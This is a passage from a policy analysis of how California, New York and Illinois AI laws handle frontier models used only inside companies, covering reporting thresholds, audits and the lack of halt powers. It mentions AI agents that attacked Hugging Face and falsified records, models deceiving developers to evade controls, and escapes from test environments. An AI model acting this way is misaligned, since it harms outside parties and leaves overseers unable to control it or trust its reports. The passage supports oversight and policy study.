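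*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds several weaknesses in these rules. Some duties depend on whether a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, a term neither law defines. Officials receive summaries without the underlying test results and have no independent way to check the summaries. New York learns from registration which companies are developing frontier models, but not what models they have.

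The quarterly summaries also cover only the assessments that a developer chooses to make. LawAI points out that a developer can tell California less by assessing its internal models less thoroughly. A developer's technical staff could help by pressing for detailed promises in the published framework, because a developer can be fined for breaking its framework.

California's SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. A developer has to report a loss of control or the theft of model weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. The catastrophic-risk category requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents' falsified records might qualify, though OpenAI could dispute that they increased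 the risk enough. The internal model may also have been trained with too little computation to count as a frontier model under the law.

California's governor has ordered officials to recommend amendments to cover incidents of this kind. LawAI wants developers to report every autonomous cyberattack and every escape from their controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. This would leave developers less room to decide that an incident doesn't need to be reported, because an escape is easier to identify than an increase in catastrophic risk. LawAI would also let the state demand records and testimony and bring in outside experts to examine the models.

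According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. An auditor could compare a company's reports with its internal records, which neither California nor New York requires anyone to do. But internal models can change every week, so an annual audit may describe a system that staff no longer use.

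None of the three laws appears to let an official directly halt a model. New York's legislature came closest in June 2025, when it passed a version of its bill that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. California's attorney general might ask a court for an injunction under the state's general law on unfair competition, which covers unlawful business practices. The attorney general would first have to show that the developer had broken SB 53, and a company that assesses a dangerous model, reports the danger and keeps using the model may have complied with that law.

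A developer could put a stopping rule in its own framework, for example by promising to suspend internal use if a model escapes its test environment. That promise would be enforceable, but the developer can rewrite the framework. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine for one violation is also only 0.005% of that revenue.

### The models that companies keep

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that both companies have had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. According to its article, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier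 models for internal use only.

Outsiders can't check how far ahead these models are, but the companies' responses to Axios support the general concern. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

Companies have long used models internally before selling them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Staff now often use versions with fewer safeguards than the public gets, and may let them read private code, run programs and start training runs. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. A hidden fault in an internal model could therefore affect the products and models the company builds next.

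A government that blocks a model's release doesn't prevent the developer from training it or using it internally. Suppose a government refuses to allow a release in March because the model is too good at breaking into computers. The developer can still run thousands of copies on its own servers to design a successor. When it applies to release the successor in September, officials will review a system that the rejected model helped build. The developer will have lost six months of sales, but its research may have continued at full speed.

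Lost sales matter to developers because training is expensive and investors expect a return, so most will want to release something eventually. But a company can sell a weaker model to pay for a stronger one that it keeps, and strict rules on release make that choice more attractive. The federal testing bill sponsored by Hawley and Blumenthal has this weakness because its enforcement applies only to external release, according to Kwon and Casper.

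Laws exclude research for a good reason. Nobody can find out what a model can do without running it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested for dangerous abilities. If a developer needed approval before any use, it couldn't produce the evidence the regulator would need to decide.

A power over internal use could avoid this problem by applying when a developer gives a model internet access, passwords to real systems or control over training runs. The developer could test the model in isolation without permission, but would have to show that its controls worked before connecting the model to anything else. Officials would probably need to work inside the company to enforce such a rule, much as American nuclear inspectors work at power plants. Otherwise, the government would usually have to rely on the developer, a whistleblower or a victim to learn that a model had been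 connected too early.
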